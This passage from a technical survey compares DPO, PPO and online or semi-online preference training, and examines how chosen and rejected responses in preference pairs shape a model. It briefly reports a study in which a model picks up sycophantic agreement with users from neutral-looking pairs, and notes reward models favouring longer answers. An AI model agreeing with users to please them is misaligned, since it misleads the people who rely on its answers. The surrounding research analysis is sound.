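Xu and colleagues found that PPO outperformed DPO on dialogue, safety and code. For dialogue, they trained Llama-2-7B on the Anthropic conversations that Rafailov and colleagues used. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. On SafeRLHF, the best-prepared DPO model came close to PPO in safety, but the dataset's own evaluation models rated PPO's answers considerably more helpful.

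The gap between PPO and DPO was widest on CodeContest, a set of harder competition problems. The starting model solved 15.2% of the test problems when it could generate 1,000 programs for each and submit ten. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while DPO reduced it to zero and left the model writing many meaningless snippets.

A score of zero suggests that the DPO run broke down, so it is weak evidence of how well a working run would have done. The DPO pairs were correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, whereas PPO trained on the model's own programs and received its reward directly from the tests. The experiment therefore changed the source of the programs as well as the algorithm. Xu and colleagues had also searched for the settings that made PPO succeed, while their experiments on improving DPO focused on its data.

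*Unpacking DPO and PPO* kept the data the same. Its researchers trained Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, on each of five preference datasets, and fitted PPO's reward model to the same pairs that DPO used. The average over 11 benchmarks was higher for PPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average:

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
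| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's coding advantage appeared on every dataset, but its safety advantage came entirely from one, a collection of votes by visitors to the Chatbot Arena website, on which PPO scored 79.4 for safety and DPO 67.3. DPO was slightly ahead on safety across the other four datasets together. PPO models were also much more likely to work through a mathematics problem step by step, which may explain some of their gain in reasoning.

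PPO's lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant, but it is small compared with other differences in the same study. The same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback scores 62.2 in one table and 61.7 in another. The choice of dataset mattered far more than the algorithm, with DPO's average ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets tested. On Anthropic's human-labelled conversations, PPO led by only 0.1 points. *Tulu 3* reports that PPO's average scores were slightly lower than DPO's.

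Once a reward model exists, PPO can also train on prompts for which nobody has labelled any answers, an advantage that a comparison on identical data leaves out. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The policy's accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 46% to 62%. With the same reward model and general prompts from UltraFeedback, it rose to 58%.

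### Why fresh samples help

During training, a model can begin to make mistakes that it did not make when the data were collected. If many pairs about elderly drivers favour recommending a driving assessment, as in the example of the father's keys, the model may start to recommend one to everyone, including someone whose father has just failed one. If none of the fixed pairs contains that bad advice, no label marks it as the worse answer. A method that samples new answers during training would produce the advice, a labeller or reward model would give it a low score, and the next update would make it less likely.

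A policy can minimise the DPO loss and still favour responses outside the preference data. If the data for a prompt consist of a single pair, the loss reaches its minimum when the rejected response has zero probability, regardless of how the policy divides the rest between the chosen response and all others. Xu and colleagues construct a policy that minimises the loss while giving the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and a response outside the data 0.9. The effect was milder in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight possible responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. Their reward model also overrated some responses outside the data, but PPO's KL penalty applied to every sampled response and kept the probability of those responses low.

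It is less obvious why sampling new answers should help when a reward model judges them. The reward model learned from the same human labels as DPO, so the new answers add no information about what people want. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated this experimentally in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges to relabel four public datasets. In the offline runs, they trained 770-million-parameter policies directly on those labels. In the online runs, they trained a second preference model, the same size as the policies, on the same labels and then used it to judge pairs of newly sampled answers.

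Both the online and offline runs used the IPO loss, which is related to DPO but aims for a fixed gap between the two responses' log-ratios instead of an ever larger one. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues did not equalise computation between the two kinds of run, and they searched over settings only for the offline runs, which if anything favoured them.

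To test whether the online runs did better simply because they saw a wider range of answers, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy saw the same answers and labels in a different order, but on most datasets it did little better than the ordinary offline runs. This result counts against coverage as a full explanation of the gap, although Raheja and Pochhi explain the gap with a theorem about coverage. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that pairs can be slightly out of date and still be useful.

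Training on better answers did not close the gap between offline and online methods either. Tang and colleagues had a fully trained online policy write both responses in every pair, but the offline policy trained on these pairs ended up only slightly better than the starting model. Pairs worked better when the starting model had written at least one of the responses. This may be because a strong model's answers are too different from what the policy currently writes, so comparing two of them does not correct the policy's mistakes.

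The offline policies wrote worse answers than the online policies, even though they ranked more of the dataset's pairs correctly (about 60 to 70%, compared with fewer than half). The separate preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size, which fits the argument by Shi and colleagues that a policy has to learn a more complicated function than a reward model. Online training can therefore use the more accurate model to score answers that the policy is likely to give.

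The gap narrowed only slowly when Tang and colleagues scaled the policies up to 11 billion parameters. They used older models and a simulated labeller, and they expected DPO to behave like IPO but did not show that it does.

### Iterative and semi-online DPO

Iterative DPO adds sampling between rounds of ordinary DPO. The current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a labeller or reward model picks a better and a worse answer, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new policy generates the answers for the next round and often also becomes the reference model.

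In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, iterative DPO matched PPO on safety but not on helpfulness. A model fine-tuned on safe responses wrote the answers for the first round, and a reward model labelled them. The share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after that round to 99.7% after the second. Ordinary DPO, starting from the same model but using the unfiltered dataset, had reached 71.8%. Helpfulness hardly changed over four rounds and remained well below PPO's. On the APPS programming problems, where tests measured correctness almost perfectly, iterative DPO did worse than the starting model at all three sizes. The 34-billion-parameter version solved 34.2% of introductory problems, compared with 38.6% before training and 44.4% after PPO.

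Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tried much shorter rounds. In their set-up, one copy of the model generates answers while another trains, and the generating copy receives the new weights after every $s$ updates. With $s=1$, DPO is fully online. If the generating copy never receives new weights, DPO is offline, and all the pairs come from the starting model. They call anything in between semi-online DPO.

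They compared these versions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. All runs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored the answers to ordinary chat prompts. The table gives the accuracy of the mathematics models on Math500, and the results of the chat models on two benchmarks in which a GPT-4 model acts as judge:

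| Training | Math500 (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | not used | not used |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | not used | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

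Offline DPO improved the model but fell well short of every method that generated new samples during training. Since the starting model had written the answers in the offline pairs, the shortfall cannot come from using another model's answers. On mathematics, the semi-online, online and GRPO results are too close to rank. On chat, online DPO led on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO led on Arena-Hard, so neither was clearly better. The experiment covers one starting model, and its error estimates for mathematics reflect repeated sampling from the trained models, not repeated training.

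DPO did much better in these experiments than in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. One possible reason is that the rounds were short, so even at $s=100$ the generating model was never far behind the model being trained. Another is how the pairs were chosen. Where the model had written no correct program, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the chosen response, while Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any prompt for which the model's answers were all correct or all wrong. Neither team tested these explanations, and the tasks and base models also differed.

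Like offline DPO, semi-online DPO needs no value model, and each update uses only two answers per prompt, which takes less memory than training on a whole group as GRPO does. Between weight transfers, the generating copy can answer many prompts in parallel without waiting for the training copy. The time saved depends on the software, and Lanchantin and colleagues expect the saving to matter most for large models, which are slow to sample from.

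Without a fixed dataset, the developer loses much of DPO's computational savings, because responses must be sampled during training. If the reference model changes between rounds, the developer must also recompute its log-probabilities. DPO may also become harder to control. Lanchantin and colleagues saw frequent sudden failures in their DPO runs, which they reduced by adjusting the optimiser. On chat prompts, $s=100$ was too unstable to use.

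A person or a model also has to label the new pairs. Lanchantin and colleagues trained their chat models for 1,500 updates with roughly 31 prompts per update, or about 47,000 pairs. At a minute per comparison, a single person would need nearly 800 hours to label them. A reward model can label the pairs instead, but its errors then enter the training data, as they do in PPO. In the chat experiments, answers grew longer during online training because the reward model favoured longer ones, and Lanchantin and colleagues had to correct for this when choosing which version of each model to keep.

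When a project relies on a small expert panel, offline DPO trains the model only on comparisons that the experts made. If the project uses a reward model, the experts' comparisons train that model, which is then used to make tens of thousands of further judgements in their place. If the reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, it will apply the panel's majority view to prompts on which the experts might have disagreed.

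Raheja and Pochhi describe a less resource-intensive compromise called HyPO. It applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh samples from the policy. The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to each sample, so the samples need no labels. HyPO can keep the policy from drifting towards answers outside the data, but it provides no information about which of the policy's new answers are good.

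### DPO in open training recipes

DPO spread first among developers of open models. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lists Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tulu 2 among the models trained with it, while Xu and colleagues say ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. Open recipes have since begun to use reinforcement learning to train models on problems whose answers a program can check. Lanchantin and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO at large scale on both checkable and open-ended tasks. They also cite the Tulu 3 project, which used reinforcement learning on checkable problems in addition to DPO.

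A recipe that uses both kinds of training has to put them in some order, and the order can matter a great deal. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with online DPO in both stages, using a reward model for chat and a program for mathematics:

| Order of training | Math500 (%) | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 61.2 |
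| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Both mixed together | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on chat last erased the model's gains in mathematics and left its score below the initial 47.4%. Training on mathematics last preserved most of those gains without lowering the chat score. This supports doing preference training first and training on checkable answers afterwards, or mixing the two. However, this was a single experiment on an eight-billion-parameter model, and both stages used the same algorithm, so it doesn't show that offline DPO followed by GRPO would behave the same way.

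### Conditions that favour each method

Offline DPO suits projects where labels are scarce and only human judgement can tell good answers from bad ones. For example, no program can check advice about an elderly father's driving, and a reward model fitted to a few thousand expert comparisons would have to score answers that no expert has seen. However, in a small experiment by Shi and colleagues, an explicit reward model performed better than DPO as the number of pairs shrank. A developer with few labels can hold back some pairs, fit a reward model to the rest and check how often it agrees with the experts before relying on it to score sampled answers.

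The experiments by Tang and colleagues suggest how to spend a limited labelling budget. The starting model should write at least one response in each pair, and preferably both, so that the labels apply to answers it is likely to give. If the panel has time for a second session, the developer can save some of the budget, train once, and have the experts compare the new model's answers. This gives one round of iterative DPO without a reward model. None of the comparisons above tested so few human-labelled rounds, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

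Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive when a program can check the answers and the developer can pay for sampling. Tests for code and reference answers for mathematics can judge an almost unlimited number of answers, and they are much harder to exploit than a reward model. PPO and GRPO can use these scores directly, whereas DPO needs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, so it learns nothing from prompts that the model always or never solves. GRPO learns nothing from those prompts either, because every answer in the group gets the same score and none is above average. On these tasks, online or semi-online DPO is a serious alternative to GRPO, but offline DPO is hard to recommend except as a cheap first attempt.

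For general chat with a good reward model, the choice is closer. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO beat offline DPO by less than a point on average and took about eight times as long to train. Improving the dataset helped more than changing the algorithm. A small team would probably do best to improve its preference pairs and run DPO first. If the model makes mistakes that the pairs do not cover, the team can add fresh samples, starting with a few rounds of iterative DPO.

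## Building the two responses in each pair

To build a preference dataset, a developer has to choose the prompts, the source of the responses, the quality gap between the two responses in each pair, and the number of pairs. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from synthetic data, in which language models write the responses and a reward model or another language model labels them.

### Prompts

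DPO gives the model direct information only about the situations in its prompts. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how TeleAI, part of China Telecom, chose its prompts. TeleAI set aside 10% of its SFT prompts for DPO, so the model had not already learned to imitate answers to them. The team wanted varied subjects and a mix of easy and hard questions, and it added prompts the previous model had answered badly. The Allen Institute for AI also targeted particular skills for its open Olmo models. The prompt list in *Olmo 3* (2025) includes 19,365 prompts on following precise instructions and 13,236 on Python algorithms.

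The responses to a prompt about values need to differ in values. If every answer to the question about the father's keys recommends a driving assessment, labellers can still prefer the clearest one, but their choices give no information about how to weigh his independence against other people's safety.

### Where the responses come from

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, compared several sources on 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained small chat models with DPO and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, with a correction for the judge's preference for long answers:

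| Source of the responses | How they picked the chosen response | Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Both from the model being trained | Reward model | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Both from Gemma-2-9B | Reward model | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Both from Mistral-7B | Reward model | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Reward model | 14.1 | 20.0 |
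| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | Always Gemma's | 13.3 | 10.3 |

The comparison is not quite even, because Huang and Goyal sampled five responses when both came from one model and kept the pair with the largest reward difference, but took only one response from each model for the mixed pairs. This cannot fully explain the results, since the Gemma pairs had a smaller average reward difference than the mixed pairs and still gave better results. The model's own responses were clearly the best source for Llama 2, but not for Llama 3.2.

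By the time of this comparison, developers were already putting the model's own answers into their pairs. In *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o scored answers from the SFT model and from other models, and the developers paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. The recipe started from 271,000 prompts, and the scoring cost about $10,000.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested how much of this on-policy data is useful. It started with pairs written by other models and mixed in 10% whose rejected responses came from the model being trained. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by about two points in the runs with good chosen responses. The paper stops at 20% because earlier work,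 including Tulu 3, had found that using a lot of on-policy data can make training unstable.

### The case for better chosen responses

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also derives the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, the minimum of the DPO loss is

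$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The result does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. The two responses are independent when one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, but not when a labeller picks the better of two answers.

According to the formula, DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel, and the policy copies the distribution of chosen responses. The paper takes this as a sign that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. The rejected responses matter less, because two very different sets of them can give similar ratios wherever chosen responses are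 common.

A second theorem covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy generates new rejected ones throughout. For small $\beta$, this is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty. Every pair then has a weight near 0.5, and lowering the probability of the policy's own samples has no average effect because its probabilities must sum to one. An experiment on UltraFeedback supports the theorem, with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 37.6% for this form of DPO and 35.8% for SFT. The result does not apply to online DPO that samples both responses afresh.

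For the main experiments, the researchers started from Tulu 3's eight-billion-parameter SFT model. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and ranked them with a large reward model. They then varied one side of the pair at a time:

| Pair | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Best response over the worst | 36.5 |
| Best over second-worst | 34.5 |
| Best over middle | 34.2 |
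| Best over second-best | 33.6 |
| Second-best over worst | 30.9 |
| Middle over worst | 26.7 |
| Second-worst over worst | 25.8 |

Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by 10.7 points, compared with 2.9 for changing the rejected one. Better chosen responses also widened the score gap between the two responses in these pairs, so a further experiment tested chosen-response quality and the gap separately. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the average chosen score from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With identical chosen responses, widening the gap from 1.92 to 3.54 increased it only from 31.6% to 33.0%.

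The rejected responses still had some effect. Among the UltraFeedback runs that used the best chosen response, pairing it with the worst one gave the highest score on four of the five benchmarks. On 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations, every combination, even those with good chosen responses, left the model worse at following precise instructions than after SFT. Because a reward model ranked the responses and a language model judged the results, some of the benefit of a "better" chosen response may come from preferences the two models share.

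### The case for contrast

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that two weak responses can improve a stronger model, provided that one is better than the other in a useful way. They tested the idea on a trait that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average before training:

| Training | Bold headings per answer afterwards |
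|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings against 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the model's responses more like the examples. DPO amplified whatever distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, until the model went far beyond both and was turning nearly every word into a heading.

This kind of overshoot follows from the formula for $\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}$. Suppose a model recommends an assessment in 70% of its answers about elderly drivers, while the chosen responses do so in 60% of cases and the rejected ones in 40%. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model's rate towards 60%. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the odds of recommending an assessment are instead multiplied by $2.25^{1/\beta}$, which raises the rate to 84% with $\beta=1$ and above 99.9% with $\beta=0.1$. A modest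 difference between the chosen and rejected responses can therefore make the model do something almost every time. It also means that the quality of the chosen responses is not a strict ceiling, even according to the theory that emphasises its importance.

Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tulu 3's preference data. They kept the prompts and the eight-billion-parameter SFT model, but had a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model write every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one write every rejected response. No judge labelled the pairs. The SFT model's average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tulu 3 dataset. GPT-4o rated the Qwen model's chosen responses at 3.98 out of 5 and Tulu 3's at 4.44. In a separate check, GPT-4o preferred the larger Qwen model's response in 80.5% of the pairs, so model size was a noisy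 but usable label.

Their explanation is that the errors of the two weak models partly cancel. In a simplified proof, each model is a direction in a space of many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the correct direction. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of that angle for the chosen model, the rejected model and the student in training. With enough dimensions and the right amount of training, the student very probably improves if

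$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,s$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the two teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. Take cosines of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which correspond to accuracies of about 60%, 56% and 67%. The left side is then 0.075, so the student improves as long as $s$ is below 0.15. Unrelated errors in many dimensions are almost perpendicular, which keeps $s$ near zero. Language models trained on similar text may have related errors, though, and in that case the guarantee could fail.

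The Olmo 3 developers used the method for their reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning on certain completions no longer improved the model, but those completions became useful again when the developers paired them with even worse ones.

### How far the two findings conflict

Both groups trained the same Tulu 3 model, so the disagreement does not come from the starting point. Geng and colleagues' data may partly explain it. They built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Benchmark scores rose with the quality gap between the two responses until the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. Raising the quality of the chosen responses also helped, but only until they were about as good as the Tulu model's own. When the chosen responses came from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker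 than the Tulu model, the improvement was smaller than the gap alone would predict.

The findings are compatible if a pair has to meet two thresholds, one for the gap and one for the quality of the chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may have tested gaps that were already large enough and chosen responses that were often too weak. However, its gains from better chosen responses showed no sign of levelling off, which does not fit this account. Moving from the second-best to the best chosen response raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.6 points, more than any earlier step. The choice of measure may partly explain this, because Geng and colleagues found their plateau in an average that includes knowledge, mathematics and code. Scores on the other benchmarks in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* also changed much less than the win rate.

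A developer with a limited budget can first check that the chosen responses are at least as good as what the model already writes and that the rejected ones are clearly worse. After that, making the rejected responses even worse is unlikely to help much. Paying to improve the chosen responses may improve chat quality, but the two studies disagree on how much.

### Differences other than quality

Two responses that differ in quality usually differ in many other ways too. Huang and Goyal devised a score, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), that favours pairs with a large difference in quality and little other difference:

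$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two responses' reward scores, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. If two responses differ by 0.04 in reward, by 400 edits and by 99 in log-probability, their DCRM is 0.01/500, or 0.00002. Another pair that differs by 0.03 in reward, but by only 150 edits and 49 in log-probability, has a DCRM nearly twice as high.

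Across the datasets that Huang and Goyal tried, average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement in AlpacaEval win rate, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone. They also used DCRM to choose new pairs from responses already collected. For Llama 3.2, this raised the win rate from 20.0% to 24.5% with mixed Gemma and Mistral pairs, and from 22.8% to 24.8% with the model's own responses. The exact formula seems less important than the idea. In a test on Llama 2, leaving out the edit distance raised the win rate from 22.4% to 24.0%, although it lowered the score on Arena-Hard. Leaving out the reward difference reduced the win rate to 14.8%.

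Irrelevant differences between chosen and rejected responses do harm when they are consistent across pairs. In the dataset that always preferred Gemma's response to Mistral's, the chosen responses contained more emojis, and so did the trained model's answers. DPO can only learn from the differences between chosen and rejected responses, and its loss doesn't distinguish a better argument from a change of style.

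Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such a shortcut can be. Suppose one model always writes the chosen response and another always writes the rejected one, and they use some feature, such as bullet points, at rates $p_c$ and $p_r$. Someone who guessed the label from that feature alone, tossing a coin when both responses or neither had it, would be right with probability

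$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If bullet points appear in 80% of one model's answers and 30% of the other's, someone could use them alone to guess which model wrote an answer and be right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower this figure. An average over the whole dataset can hide the problem. If the larger model uses more headings in mathematics and fewer in ordinary chat, the differences may cancel overall, but the model being trained can still learn a separate shortcut for each subject.

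Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for Olmo 2's one-billion-parameter model, kept its prompts, and replaced its responses with responses from pairs of models in the same family. They always marked the larger model's response as preferred. The original dataset, which used many models and a judge, raised the Olmo model's average score by 4.8 points, while the replacement datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. Models trained on pairs from two generators ranked about 27% more of their training pairs correctly but did worse on benchmarks. They had probably learned to recognise which model wrote each response.

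Length was the most obvious clue. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B and in 87% of pairs from two Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in the original dataset. The two responses in pairs from Olmo 2 models hardly differed in length, but these pairs still trained the model poorly. Given one answer from each Olmo model to a mathematics question, a simple classifier that saw only formatting would correctly identify the larger model's answer 83% of the time. For another pair of models it was always right. Curci and colleagues did not remove these features and train again, so they have not proved that formatting caused the poor results.

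These results conflict with Geng and colleagues' success with two generators. Geng and colleagues also trained Olmo 2's seven-billion-parameter SFT model, and their weak pairs raised its average from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 from its original preference data. The two groups used different generators, and Curci and colleagues trained mostly smaller models or ones that were already finished assistants. Delta learning is cheap but can fail, and no one has yet repeated one group's experiment with the other's models to find out why.

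Using more models to write the responses weakens the link between style and label. Curci and colleagues tried nine generators, ranked by benchmark score, still without a judge. The average improvement rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B, but Mistral-7B did no better than before. The results stayed well below those from the original data. Using more models cannot remove a feature that accompanies quality in all of them, such as length if stronger models generally write longer answers.

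A model may pick up behaviour as well as format from the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can acquire a tendency to agree with the user from pairs that look neutral. If so, reading the pairs for objectionable content will not catch every problem. The same risk arises when experts write the chosen responses and a model writes the rejected ones, because every sign of human authorship then predicts which response is chosen.

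Before training, a developer can fit a small classifier to predict the preference labels from length and formatting alone. If it does much better than chance, the language model can use the same clues. The developer can then add pairs in which the shorter or plainer response is better, or take both responses from the same model.

### Pairs that help one model and harm another

The effect of a preference pair depends partly on what the model already does, because DPO gives a larger gradient weight to pairs that the model's implicit reward ranks wrongly. The same pair also changes the parameters of different models in different ways, and the effect on their other answers differs too.

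Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, used an influence score to measure the effect of individual pairs. The score compares the gradient of one training pair with the average gradient over a set of validation pairs. A high score means training on the pair should reduce the loss on the validation set. They calculated the score for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs on two small models, divided the pairs into thirds and continued training on each third separately.

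The pairs with the lowest scores made the models worse at ranking held-out pairs. Those with the highest scores helped at first, but then the held-out loss rose as the models overfitted to a narrow group of pairs. Only the middle third improved the models steadily. Zhang and colleagues explain that preference labels are subjective, so the validation set is an imperfect guide to what people want.

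The full calculation took about ten hours for a one-billion-parameter model. A cheaper version took five minutes. It uses each pair's margin and the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set, and keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates against each model's own SFT version:

| Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
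|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4's scores | 81.1 | 63.8 |
| 64% chosen by a reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |
| 64% chosen for the model in training | 87.1 | 71.5 |

Selecting pairs by GPT-4's scores helped Llama but not Qwen. The pairs selected by the cheaper method overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. Both results support the claim that a pair's value depends on the model being trained.

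A pair can be too hard for a model because the model may rank it wrongly even after some training, or because it may be unable to write anything like either response. Geng and colleagues saw signs of the second problem when they paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one. These were the only two of their 21 datasets that left the eight-billion-parameter model worse than before training. The probabilities of both responses fell during training, and Geng and colleagues suspect the model was unlearning good behaviour, because even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

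The evidence that individual hard pairs cause harm is weaker. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama only on the pairs their method had discarded, it still beat its SFT version in 61% of comparisons. The discarded pairs, which included both easy and hard ones, were therefore less useful on the whole rather than damaging.

This kind of filtering can also narrow the range of values in the data. A low margin can mean that the label is wrong or that the labeller holds a view the model has not learned. If most validation pairs put road safety first, pairs from a labeller who puts the father's independence first will tend to oppose the average gradient and receive low influence scores. With an expert panel, sending such pairs back for a second look is safer than deleting them automatically.

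### A published selection rule

Wang and colleagues describe how TeleAI turned scored answers into pairs. For each prompt, they took one answer from each of several outside models and multiple answers from their own latest TeleChat models. A program checked answers to mathematics and coding problems, and a language model scored open-ended answers from 0 to 10 for usefulness, adherence to instructions, integrity and accuracy. The chosen response had to have the highest score for its prompt and score at least 8. The rejected response had to come from a TeleChat model and score at least two points lower. If an outside model and a TeleChat model tied for the top score, they chose the TeleChat answer.

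Suppose the candidates for the question about the father's keys received these scores:

| Answer | Writer | Score | Use under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Recommends an assessment and explains how to book it | Outside model | 9 | None, because B has priority in a tie |
| B. Recommends an assessment and suggests how to raise it with him | TeleChat | 9 | Chosen |
| C. Recommends an assessment without details | TeleChat | 8 | None, because it is only one point below B |
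| D. Advises taking the keys at once | TeleChat | 7 | Rejected |
| E. Misdescribes the assessment | TeleChat | 5 | Rejected |
| F. Refuses to answer | Outside model | 2 | None, because an outside model wrote it |

The rule gives two pairs, B over D and B over E. If no answer had scored at least 8, the prompt would have produced no pairs, however large the gaps between the answers' scores.

The minimum score keeps weak answers from being used as chosen responses, and the two-point gap guards against small errors by the judge. Because the rejected responses always come from TeleChat, the model learns from its own mistakes. But when the chosen response comes from an outside model, the two responses also differ in which model wrote them, which is the kind of clue Curci and colleagues warn about. Giving TeleChat's answers priority in ties reduces this problem but does not remove it. Wang and colleagues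 do not test the rule against alternatives, so it is unclear whether its thresholds are the best ones.

The rule also treats differences in values as differences in quality. The pair B over E corrects a factual mistake, while B over D records the judge's view that an assessment is better than immediate action. If the judge had given D an 8, the rule would have dropped the pair because the gap was too small. On contested questions, the dataset therefore keeps only the judge's strong preferences.

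### The number of pairs

Wang and colleagues kept up to four randomly chosen pairs per prompt and ended with 98,273 pairs, so they must have used at least 24,569 prompts. They did this in three rounds, sampling new answers from the latest models each time. Once a judge has scored all the answers to a prompt, making several pairs from them takes little extra work. But under this rule the pairs often share the same chosen response, so four pairs from one prompt contain less information than four from different prompts.

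At this scale, losing some of the data may matter little. Zhang and colleagues removed about a third of their pairs at random, which lowered Llama's AlpacaEval win rate by 2.5 points and did not lower Qwen's. Choosing which pairs to keep to suit the model gave better results than using all of them. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the best pairs from UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 36.5%, against 20.9% for the best pairs from Open Assistant 2. UltraFeedback supplied nine times as many prompts, but the prompts and responses were also different, so the result does not show how much the number of prompts mattered.

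A human panel could not work at these volumes. A panel with time for 2,000 comparisons could cover 2,000 prompts once each or 500 prompts four times each, and none of these experiments tested which would train the model better.

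## How expert labels differ from crowd labels

People who label the same two responses often disagree about which is better, and DPO trains on whichever label enters the dataset. Few datasets have labels from both experts and crowds on the same pairs, so it is hard to find out how far the two groups differ. MultiPref is the main exception. Most other recent studies of expert labelling had no crowd labels, so they measure how much experts disagree with one another, but not whether a crowd would disagree more or less.

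### The two pools in MultiPref

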